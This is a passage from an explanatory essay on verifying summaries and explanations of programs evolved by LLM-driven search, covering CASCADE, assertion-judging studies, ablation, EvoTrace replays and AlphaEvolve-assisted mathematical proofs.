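In a recorded test, c12 might put an item of 60 into the bin with 90 units free when the other bins have 75 and 150 free. A judge who knows only that c12 "prefers fuller bins" should call the summary incorrect for this case, because the bin with 75 free was fuller. A vaguer summary might leave the case undecidable, which is also useful to know. This check is easier for the judge than a prediction test because the judge sees the result and only has to decide whether the summary allows it.

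In *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the documentation into a list of testable statements of the form "if this condition holds, then this happens" and writes a test for each. The system then runs these tests on the existing code. A failed test could mean that the documentation is wrong, or that the model misunderstood it and wrote a bad test.

To tell these apart, the model writes a new version of the code from the documentation, and the system runs the same tests on it.

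| Existing code | New code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | This test shows no inconsistency |
| Fails | Fails | The test is wrong |
| Fails | Passes | The documentation and the existing code disagree |
| Passes | Fails | The new code is wrong |

CASCADE reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse. It uses the new code to check the tests, whereas a rebuilding test uses new code to grade the documentation.

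Kiecker and colleagues collected 71 wrong descriptions that Java developers had corrected, and paired each with its corrected version. CASCADE flagged 15 of the wrong descriptions and 2 of the correct ones, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. When it used failed tests alone, it flagged 41 of the wrong descriptions but also 27 of the correct ones. Asking the same model directly whether the text matched the code gave a precision of 0.53 to 0.59.

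Precision also depends on how common errors are. When only 10% of the descriptions were wrong, CASCADE's precision fell to 0.39, because it wrongly flagged a few of every hundred correct descriptions and most descriptions were correct. The precision of the four direct questions fell to between 0.10 and 0.20. Nobody knows what share of the statements in summaries of evolved programs is false, so neither precision figure for CASCADE can be assumed to apply to them.

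Both false alarms on the balanced set arose because the documentation was incomplete and the model filled the gap in the same wrong way in the test and in the new code. This could easily happen with c12. If a summary sentence mentions only a preference for tight fits, the model might write a test that expects BestFit's choice and new code that behaves like BestFit. The new code would pass the test and c12 would fail it, so CASCADE would report an inconsistency. The sentence would be vague rather than false, but the alarm would still show how it misleads readers.

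CASCADE has also found errors that are hard to spot by reading. The documentation of one method in a widely used Java library wrongly described its text matching as case-insensitive. The comparison happens in another method, and GPT-4.1 mini usually missed the error when asked directly. Across the nine projects with listed results, CASCADE found 30 real inconsistencies and raised 44 false alarms, mostly with an older model. Kiecker and colleagues reported 13 of the real ones, and developers have since fixed 10.

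A real mismatch between an evolved program and its summary means the summary is wrong, because the code is the standard. In ordinary software, either the documentation or the code may need fixing. In one of the reported cases, the code was at fault because a random-number function crashed on values its documentation allowed.

### Turning sentences into assertions

A test covers one input at a time. An assertion is a line of code that checks a general condition and stops the program with an error if it is false. To turn a sentence into an assertion, someone has to decide exactly what each word refers to in the program.

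In the following code, `free` lists the free space in every bin that has room for the item, before c12 places it. `chosen` is the position in that list of the bin c12 picks. Two assertions express the exact description of c12 for whole-number sizes:

```python
def group(gap):                        # groups of gaps that c12 scores alike
    return 0 if gap <= 2 else 1 if gap <= 3 else 2 if gap <= 5 else 3

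gaps  = [f - item for f in free]
tight = [i for i, g in enumerate(gaps) if g <= 7]
roomy = [i for i, g in enumerate(gaps) if g >= 22]

# With a tight fit: the earliest bin in the tightest group
assert not tight or chosen == min(tight, key=lambda i: group(gaps[i]))

# Without a tight fit: the earliest bin with at least 22 units left
assert tight or chosen == roomy[0]
```

One way to check these conditions is to run them as assertions after every placement. The 20 sequences of 120 items that c12 evolved on would give 2,400 placements to check. The description is wrong if any assertion fails, but even if none fails, it may still be wrong for some combination of bins that never came up.

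A proof can cover every combination, and the one for c12 is short. Bins with gaps of up to 7 score more than all others, and tighter groups score more than looser ones, so if any bin has a gap of up to 7, c12 picks the earliest bin in the tightest group. Otherwise, c12 picks the earliest bin with a gap of 22 or more, because an empty bin always scores more than bins with gaps of 8 to 21, as the worked example showed.

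The proof depends on a few assumptions, including that an empty bin with a capacity of 150 units is always available. If the bins held 110 units, an item of 100 would leave only 10 units in an empty bin. `roomy` would then be empty, and without a tight fit the second assertion would crash. A formal specification has to include such assumptions along with the conditions.

### What a proof leaves open

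A proof shows that a condition always holds, but not that the condition means the same as the original sentence. Take the false statement that c12 uses the tightest bin whenever some bin would have at most 7 units left. A model might translate it like this:

```python
assert not tight or gaps[chosen] <= 7
```

The argument above proves that c12 meets this condition. But the condition only requires c12 to choose some tight bin, not the tightest one. When two bins have 62 and 60 units free, in that order, c12 puts an item of 60 in the bin with 62 free, so the sentence is false even though the condition meant to translate it has been proved.

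Planted changes can expose a condition that is too weak. For example, the earlier change to c12 sends an item of 60 to a bin with 78 units free instead of one with 90. The exact assertion about roomy bins fails, but the weak condition still passes because there is no tight fit. This result shows only that the condition misses something, and someone still has to compare the condition with the sentence in the summary.

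That comparison is difficult even for short functions. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote an assertion that whenever the function returns true, the list must contain two different numbers closer together than the threshold.

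This assertion checks nothing when the function returns "no". It also wrongly ignores pairs of equal numbers, whose difference is zero. For the list 2, 2 and a threshold of 1, the function correctly returns "yes", but the assertion fails.

Kaufman and colleagues ran the experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. They used 26 short functions and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, all written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant judged ten assertions, most of which came with an explanatory comment that could be exact, too strict, too loose or wrong. Participants could see the function and its documentation, and were told to assume the function was correct.

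Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, so their judgment was better than guessing but far from reliable. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Experience with programming or with assertions didn't predict who did better.

The largest difference was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. Participants recognised the correct assertion as correct 92% of the time, but recognised the incorrect one as incorrect only 10% of the time. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed when an element appeared twice in the first list.

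Plain-language comments didn't help participants judge formal conditions more accurately overall, even when the comments were exact. When a comment left out part of the condition, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment, but more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They often looked for an input that would break an assertion, but usually only after they suspected a mistake. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. A tool could therefore help by showing concrete inputs from the start. For example, bins with 62 and 60 units free would clearly show the problem with the weak condition about c12.

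Old models wrote the assertions in this experiment, and newer models would probably write better ones. But the participants had trouble noticing errors, and rarer errors may be no easier to notice.

### Tracing every number to its source

Numbers are easier to check than most statements. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) describes a small model trained to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of going to college, and to explain each estimate in prose. Each explanation draws on a breakdown of the estimate. For one student, the breakdown starts with the average effect, 0.2289. Five contributions from characteristics such as family income and earlier results lower it by 0.0340 in total, and an unexplained remainder adds 0.0201, which gives an estimate of 0.2150.

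An automatic audit checks that the sum is right, that the prose gives each listed characteristic with its value and contribution, and that every number in the prose comes from the breakdown.

Of 1,834 explanations, 98.8% passed in full. The rest contained small errors, such as a word meaning "raises" next to a negative contribution, and none contained an invented number.

However, the audit compares the prose with a breakdown the model itself produced. To see what this misses, Pan and colleagues used simulated data with known true effects. When the small model had learned from the true effects, its estimates correlated with them at more than 0.9. When it had learned from a realistic statistical estimate, the correlation fell to about 0.72, and on average 26% of the characteristics it cited were irrelevant. The explanations passed the audit 99.8% of the time in both cases.

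A similar audit of a program summary would take little effort and would catch misquoted constants and scores. It would need to check numbers against several kinds of source, because some correct numbers don't appear in the code. The threshold of 21 in the description of c14 comes from measurements, and the 22 in the description of c12 follows from a 21 in the code. The audit would still miss false claims about correct numbers. For example, the paper that *ResearchEVO* generated gives the right factors for its quantum decoder but misstates how they were chosen.

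### Statements no checker can settle

None of these methods can show whether c12 is "robust", because the word doesn't specify a condition. c12 beats BestFit on long sequences of the items it evolved on, loses on short ones, and comes second to BestFit across twelve other datasets. Someone could cite these results for or against robustness. "Elegant" and "sophisticated" have the same problem. The code can't show whether c12 is "novel" either, because that depends on other people's work.

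"Physically motivated" is harder to restate as a testable claim because it describes why a component was added, which the finished code doesn't record. A description saved during the search might include the model's stated reason, but a component can have a sensible physical motivation and still do almost nothing, as with MadEvolve's direction-dependent smoothing.

The checkers would treat a word like "robust" differently. ReFEree would probably count it as irrelevant context and lower the score, as if it were an error. METAMON's judge could answer "undecidable". CASCADE would probably find no test that exposes a conflict and report nothing, just as it would for a true statement. An audit of figures would skip the word. A checker for summaries therefore needs a separate verdict for statements it can't settle, so that readers don't assume those statements were confirmed.

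The summariser can replace a word like "robust" with a claim that someone can test, such as "c12 uses fewer bins than BestFit on sequences of 500 items between 20 and 100 units in size". "Physically motivated smoothing" could become "the smoothing raises the score", which requires an ablation to test.

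## Testing explanations of why an algorithm works

A correct description of the code can still suggest the wrong reason for a good score, as Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues found in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026). They used FunSearch to look for pairs of permutations (reorderings of n items) with a high value of the d-invariant. In a run that scored programs only at n = 11, one program reached 17. A list in its code starts at `n // 3` (a third of n, rounded down).

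The code starts the list a third of the way along, at `n // 3`, but that fraction, though the obvious explanation, isn't the reason for the program's high score. At n = 13, the same program scored only 13. A new run at that size, starting from this program, changed `n // 3` to `n // 4` and quickly reached 21. Each expression equals 3 at the size where it scored well. When Ellenberg and colleagues tried other starting points by hand, 3 seemed to be best at every size, and it apparently always gave a score of 2n − 5.

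Comparing the summary with the code would not have revealed this. Somebody had to change the program and score it again.

### Measuring what a part contributes

The usual test is ablation, which removes or disables one part and measures the change in score. A fair version retunes the remaining constants each time:

contribution = best score with the part − best score without it

Retuning an algorithm after removing a part matters because the search chose the other constants while that part was present. Suppose a program takes large steps, has a rule that shrinks them, and scores 0.90. Without the rule, the steps are too large and the score falls to 0.82. If a smaller starting step brings the score back to 0.89, the rule contributes only 0.01, whereas an ablation without retuning would have put its contribution at 0.08. Both versions should get the same amount of tuning, and if the score varies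 from run to run, a difference of 0.01 may be noise.

Li and colleagues used an ablation to show that MadEvolve's direction-dependent smoothing made no significant difference. However, a result of zero doesn't always mean that a part is useless. Suppose a program has two parts, A and B, that do the same job:

| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.90 |
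| Neither | 0.80 |

Removing either A or B alone doesn't reduce performance, because the other takes over, but removing both reduces it by 0.10. Ablating them one at a time therefore suggests, wrongly, that neither matters. The bin-packing program c12 behaves similarly. Deleting its branches for gaps of 8 to 21 one at a time changes almost nothing, but deleting them all changes its strategy.

In the table, A contributes 0 if B is present and 0.10 if it isn't. Some methods average over the two orders in which the parts could be added, and so credit each part with 0.05. But saying that the program needs either A or B is more useful to someone who wants to change the code.

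Parts can also depend on each other. If a program scored 0.90 with both A and B, but 0.80 if either or both were missing, ablating either one would lower the score by 0.10. Adding the two losses would give 0.20, twice the actual gain from having both parts.

Testing every combination of parts soon takes a lot of computation, since ten parts can be switched on and off in 1,024 ways. A good description of what the code does can help a tester find parts that seem to do the same job and remove them together.

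*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) suggests that two optimizer mechanisms, bias correction and warmup, may be redundant. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. Adam, a standard one, keeps running averages that start at zero, and bias correction compensates for this early in training. The evolved optimizer turns the correction off but uses warmup, which keeps the first steps small. Training with both, with each alone and with neither would directly test whether they are redundant.

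Another way to test an explanation is to build a new program around the supposed cause. Herrmann and Pallez reduced the strategy of c12 and c14 to two thresholds and got slightly better results. Unlike ablation, which shows whether a program needs a part, this kind of test shows whether the idea is enough without the rest of the program.

### Evidence from 121 searches

Most reports on evolved programs say that some new idea raised the score. Pelleriti and colleagues collected a dataset, EvoTrace, that makes it possible to test such claims. It contains 121 runs and 10,672 different programs. The runs used four search frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models on 16 tasks, six mathematical and ten from programming contests. EvoTrace stores the full code, prompts and scores, so the accompanying software, EvoReplay, can return to a point in a run and repeat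 it with something changed.

Pelleriti and colleagues first sorted the edits into nine types, including tuning constants, fixing bugs, removing code, adding a component and replacing a core part of the algorithm. A model judge labelled every edit. To check the judge, one researcher labelled 200 edits without seeing its answers. Agreement was good, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.77, and the judge and the researcher chose the same set of labels for 74.5% of these edits.

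Tuning constants was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Compared with other edits, those that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part had about 1.6 times the odds of raising the score, and those that added or removed an outside library had 3.6 times the odds. The 3.6 figure is the least reliable because it rests on only 104 edits and this was the only label on which the judge and the researcher agreed poorly.

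About two thirds of the edits had more than one label, which makes it hard to credit an improvement to a single idea. For example, one edit that raised a program's score by 0.067 deleted the entire final phase, but also changed the number of restarts, the length of each run, the starting temperature and the cooling rate. A report could list all these changes correctly without showing that the deleted phase had been harmful. Testing the deletion and the new constants separately would help show whether it was.

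An idea that looks new in an edit may be old, since roughly 30% of added lines restored deleted ones, typically after about five steps. In one run, the line setting a cooling rate of 0.99992 disappeared and came back twice. The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as exact copies, but they note in their appendix that the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact copies may therefore be below 30%. Researchers should search the whole lineage for a line before calling it an innovation, since the edit may just have undone an earlier mistake.

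#### Repeating the successful steps

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much depended on a particular program by returning to 36 steps at which a run had found a new best program. For each one, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original. The median new program reached 76% of the original's score.

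If different programs from the same prompt do equally well, a report shouldn't credit their performance to a detail found in only one of them. But reaching 76% of the original score doesn't mean reproducing 76% of the improvement. If the parent scored 0.95 and the original child scored 1.00, a replayed program that scored 0.76 would be much worse than the parent. One published example reached 96% of the original score, but its label, "parent-revert", suggests that the model had gone back to the parent. The experiment gives good evidence that the exact code is hard to reproduce, but weaker evidence that the improvement is easy to reproduce.

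#### Tuning the constants of an earlier program

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much a run could have gained without any new structure. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a model pick the constants worth tuning, usually about six per program. An automatic tuner then tried 24 combinations of values without changing the rest of the code. Scores rose for 22 programs, stayed the same for eight and fell for six.

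Of the 15 tuned programs compared with the best program from the end of the same run, 13 were at least as good. In the most extreme case, the run finished at 0.521, but an earlier program from that run scored 0.886 after tuning. The run's later structural changes therefore can't be necessary for a score of 0.521, even if a report makes them sound sensible.

This comparison favours the earlier programs, because the final ones didn't get the same extra tuning. With that tuning, a new structure might have scored higher than the program it replaced. But the six lower scores show that 24 attempts can miss even the values a program already had, so a longer search might have improved the earlier programs further. A report that credits a structural change should ideally give tuned scores for the program both before and after the change.

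#### Scoring on hidden tests

The contest problems have a public score, which guides the search, and a private score based on hidden tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the hidden tests. By their count, both scores improved in nine runs, and the private score fell in another nine while the public score rose. The private score didn't change in the other 12. Most of the drops were small, but three exceeded 200 rating points.

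On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. An ablation on the public tests could confirm a report's claim that a certain change raised the public score of ShinkaEvolve's program, but it would be wrong to add that the change made the program better at solving the problem. An ablation can only explain the score it measures, so testers should repeat it on inputs that the search never used.

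### Explainable benchmarking

An ablation of one finished program shows which components matter in that program on the problems tested. In *From Performance to Understanding*, Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) propose collecting this evidence across many programs and problems. They complain that benchmarking studies often include no ablations, and that systems that use language models to design algorithms rarely show which components produce good results.

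Their proposal is a loop with four steps:

1. Discover: a language model proposes and refines algorithms.
2. Explain: experiments measure how much each component and setting contributes on different problems.
3. Describe: measurable features group together problems on which the same components help.
4. Generalise: the results become design rules for each group, which guide the next search.

They call the second step explainable benchmarking. A researcher runs many combinations of components and settings, then fits a statistical model that predicts performance from the combination. The model can estimate the effect of each component and how components affect one another. In the earlier example of two redundant parts, the data would include programs with neither part, so the analysis could detect the 0.10 effect that removing one part at a time misses.

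The third step is needed because, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, all optimization algorithms perform equally well on average if nothing restricts the problems. An explanation of a good score therefore has to specify which problems it covers. For c12, a useful description of those problems would probably include the size of the smallest item, since small items could fill the gaps that c12 avoids leaving.

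Van Stein and colleagues present this method as a vision, and it would be difficult to apply to evolved programs. It works best on algorithms built from components that a researcher can switch on and off. An evolved program has no such divisions, so a person or a model must first decide where each component begins and ends. A poor choice could split one mechanism in two and make both halves look essential.

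LLaMEA-SAGE, the system that turns measured code features into hints, already uses a similar statistical analysis. In an experiment on one benchmark, almost all of its hints were to increase some feature, most often the code's complexity or number of parameters. Van Stein and colleagues warn that this trend applies only to that benchmark.

### Simplifying Lion

Researchers were already cutting evolved programs down to their essentials before FunSearch. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes an evolutionary search for optimizers whose developers simplified the program it found, partly by hand. The result, called Lion, changes a network's weights w according to

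w_new = w − η · (sign(m) + λ · w)

where m combines recent gradients (the directions in which the error changes fastest), η sets the size of the step, and λ pulls the weights towards zero. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of m is positive or negative. Apart from the pull towards zero, every weight therefore moves by the same amount.

Lion supposedly works because the direction of each change matters more than its size. Its rule is short, which makes this explanation easy to state and test. Lion matched or beat Adam on several language tasks and needed less memory, and Google used it in its advertising system. But its developers found cases in which the improvement was small or not statistically significant. According to a later survey, *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt jump in the sign function can keep some models from converging, and a refined version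 uses the smoother arctangent function instead.

The search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* also arrived at sign-based updates, and the paper treats this as independent evidence that they work. The agreement between the two searches makes the idea more likely to be useful, but it doesn't show how much of either optimizer's performance comes from the sign. The newer optimizer combines the sign with parts of Adam, and its training runs lasted only 500 steps.

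### When the program is a model of something else

Some evolved programs are themselves meant as explanations. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from 411 people who each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots with exploitable habits. Four language models played the same bots, 20 games against each. For each kind of player, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that predicts the player's next move from the game so far.

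A summary of a program that predicts a player's moves can misdescribe the program, or it can describe the program correctly while the program misrepresents the player. Ablation helps check only for the first error. If removing a part makes the predictions worse, the program needs that part, but the player may still choose moves by some other method.

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, without claiming that they show how the players decide. Many programs fitted about equally well, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing which ones to interpret. AlphaEvolve had scored each program on its predictions and on how hard its code is to understand. For each kind of player, they chose the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best.

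All the chosen programs learn which moves score well and track the opponent's play. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B, the weakest of the four models, only count how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro count which move the opponent tends to play after each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses an even larger table. These three models beat the bots more often than people did. Wang and colleagues suggest that they won more because they modeled their opponent in more detail.

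To test whether the programs had captured real differences between players, the researchers refitted each program's parameters to the other players' data. The programs for the three stronger models predicted one another's moves well. The program for people predicted the language models less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people less well than the program for people did. This is good evidence that people and these models play differently. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a different mechanism could produce the same moves.

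The selection rule may also affect the explanation. A larger table makes a program more complicated, so a stricter limit than 0.005 could have selected a more detailed opponent model for people too. Wang and colleagues propose searching the language models' internals for signs of these mechanisms, which would test the hypothesis more directly than better predictions could.

### Explanations confirmed by proof

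In mathematics, people can sometimes prove that an explanation is right. After their FunSearch experiments, Ellenberg and colleagues switched to AlphaEvolve and scored each program at every size n from 10 to 50. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program whose scores grew faster than any fixed multiple of n.

Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls that he and his colleagues had a program that worked, but they did not know why. They spent several days "decompiling" it into something people could understand. The code was long, and two of its most noticeable features turned out not to matter. It contained a simulated-annealing routine that they believe almost never ran, and it searched through a large class of constructions but always chose the same one. A summary based on the code alone would probably have emphasized both features.

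When n is a power of two, the part that makes the algorithm work can be described briefly. The first permutation comes from numbering the items from 0, writing each number in binary and reversing its digits. With eight items, 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6, and the full permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second permutation is the same list backwards.

Ellenberg and colleagues then proved that, for n = 2^m, all the permutations between this pair in the Bruhat order form a hypercube of dimension m · 2^(m−1). In the Bruhat order, one permutation lies below another if a series of swaps turns the first into the second and each swap increases the number of pairs that are out of order. The hypercube structure means that the permutations correspond exactly to the settings of m · 2^(m−1) independent on/off switches. The d-invariant of the pair is the same number.

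For n = 16, this gives a hypercube of dimension 32, compared with 28 for the best general construction the team knew before. For n = 32, it gives 80 instead of 60. These dimensions are within a factor of two of the largest possible.

The theorem accounts for the program's exact score when n is a power of two, but only two of the 41 sizes in the evaluation, 16 and 32, are powers of two. The team also noticed from the output that the score at size 2n seemed to be twice the score at n, plus n. AlphaEvolve supplied the permutations, but people found the short description, suspected that it led to a hypercube and wrote the proofs, as *A massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat order found by AI* points out.

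A report based only on the winning lineage would date the idea of reversing binary digits too late. Earlier in the run, other programs had already done this when n was a power of two. They performed so poorly at other sizes that the search dropped them, and none became an ancestor of the final program. AlphaEvolve later found the same permutations by another route.

Scoring programs at many sizes probably helped produce something explainable. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and distinguished two ways of using it. In "search mode", the evolved program looks for one good object within a time limit. These programs are hard to interpret, but people can still study the objects found. In "generalizer mode", the program must work for any size, which favours a general construction over a lucky search.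 This mode is harder for the system, but it led to some of their most interesting results.

One of these concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, on a finite grid where each coordinate has q possible values. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and another AI system, Deep Think, proved that it works and derived an exact formula for its size. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

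Such a proof settles whether the construction works, but it may not give people much insight. Williamson expects increasingly powerful systems to produce proofs without understanding and notes that this problem is older than language models. A decade-old computer-generated proof about Pythagorean triples takes up 200 terabytes.

A related problem shows how people can improve on an AI-generated explanation. For every point in the grid, a Nikodym set must contain a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. Again, the aim is to remove as many points as possible. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, describes how AlphaEvolve removed the points on several curved surfaces in three dimensions. Its results suggested that about 8q² points could be removed. Deep Think extended the idea to more surfaces and estimated that about 2q² · log q points could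 be removed, but its output included a caveat that the argument wasn't rigorous.

People who examined the argument found that removing points at random gives the same estimate, and this version was easy to prove. The surfaces weren't needed for that result, although they had looked like the main idea. This resembles an ablation in which replacing a part with something random doesn't reduce performance.

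The heuristic argument was still useful. It treats the chance that a line avoids a surface as the chance that a random polynomial has no roots, which is about 37% for high degrees but 50% for quadratics. Quadratic surfaces should therefore intersect fewer lines, so more surfaces could be removed. In three dimensions, the argument predicts that the coefficient can rise from 2 to about 2.89.

Deep Think failed to reproduce this prediction, and its output identified a geometric obstacle: a line that meets a quadratic surface usually meets it twice. Tao got around it by randomly putting some points back, and proved a coefficient of about 2.44 when q is odd. The final proof is entirely human-written, and Tao left the 2.89 as a conjecture.
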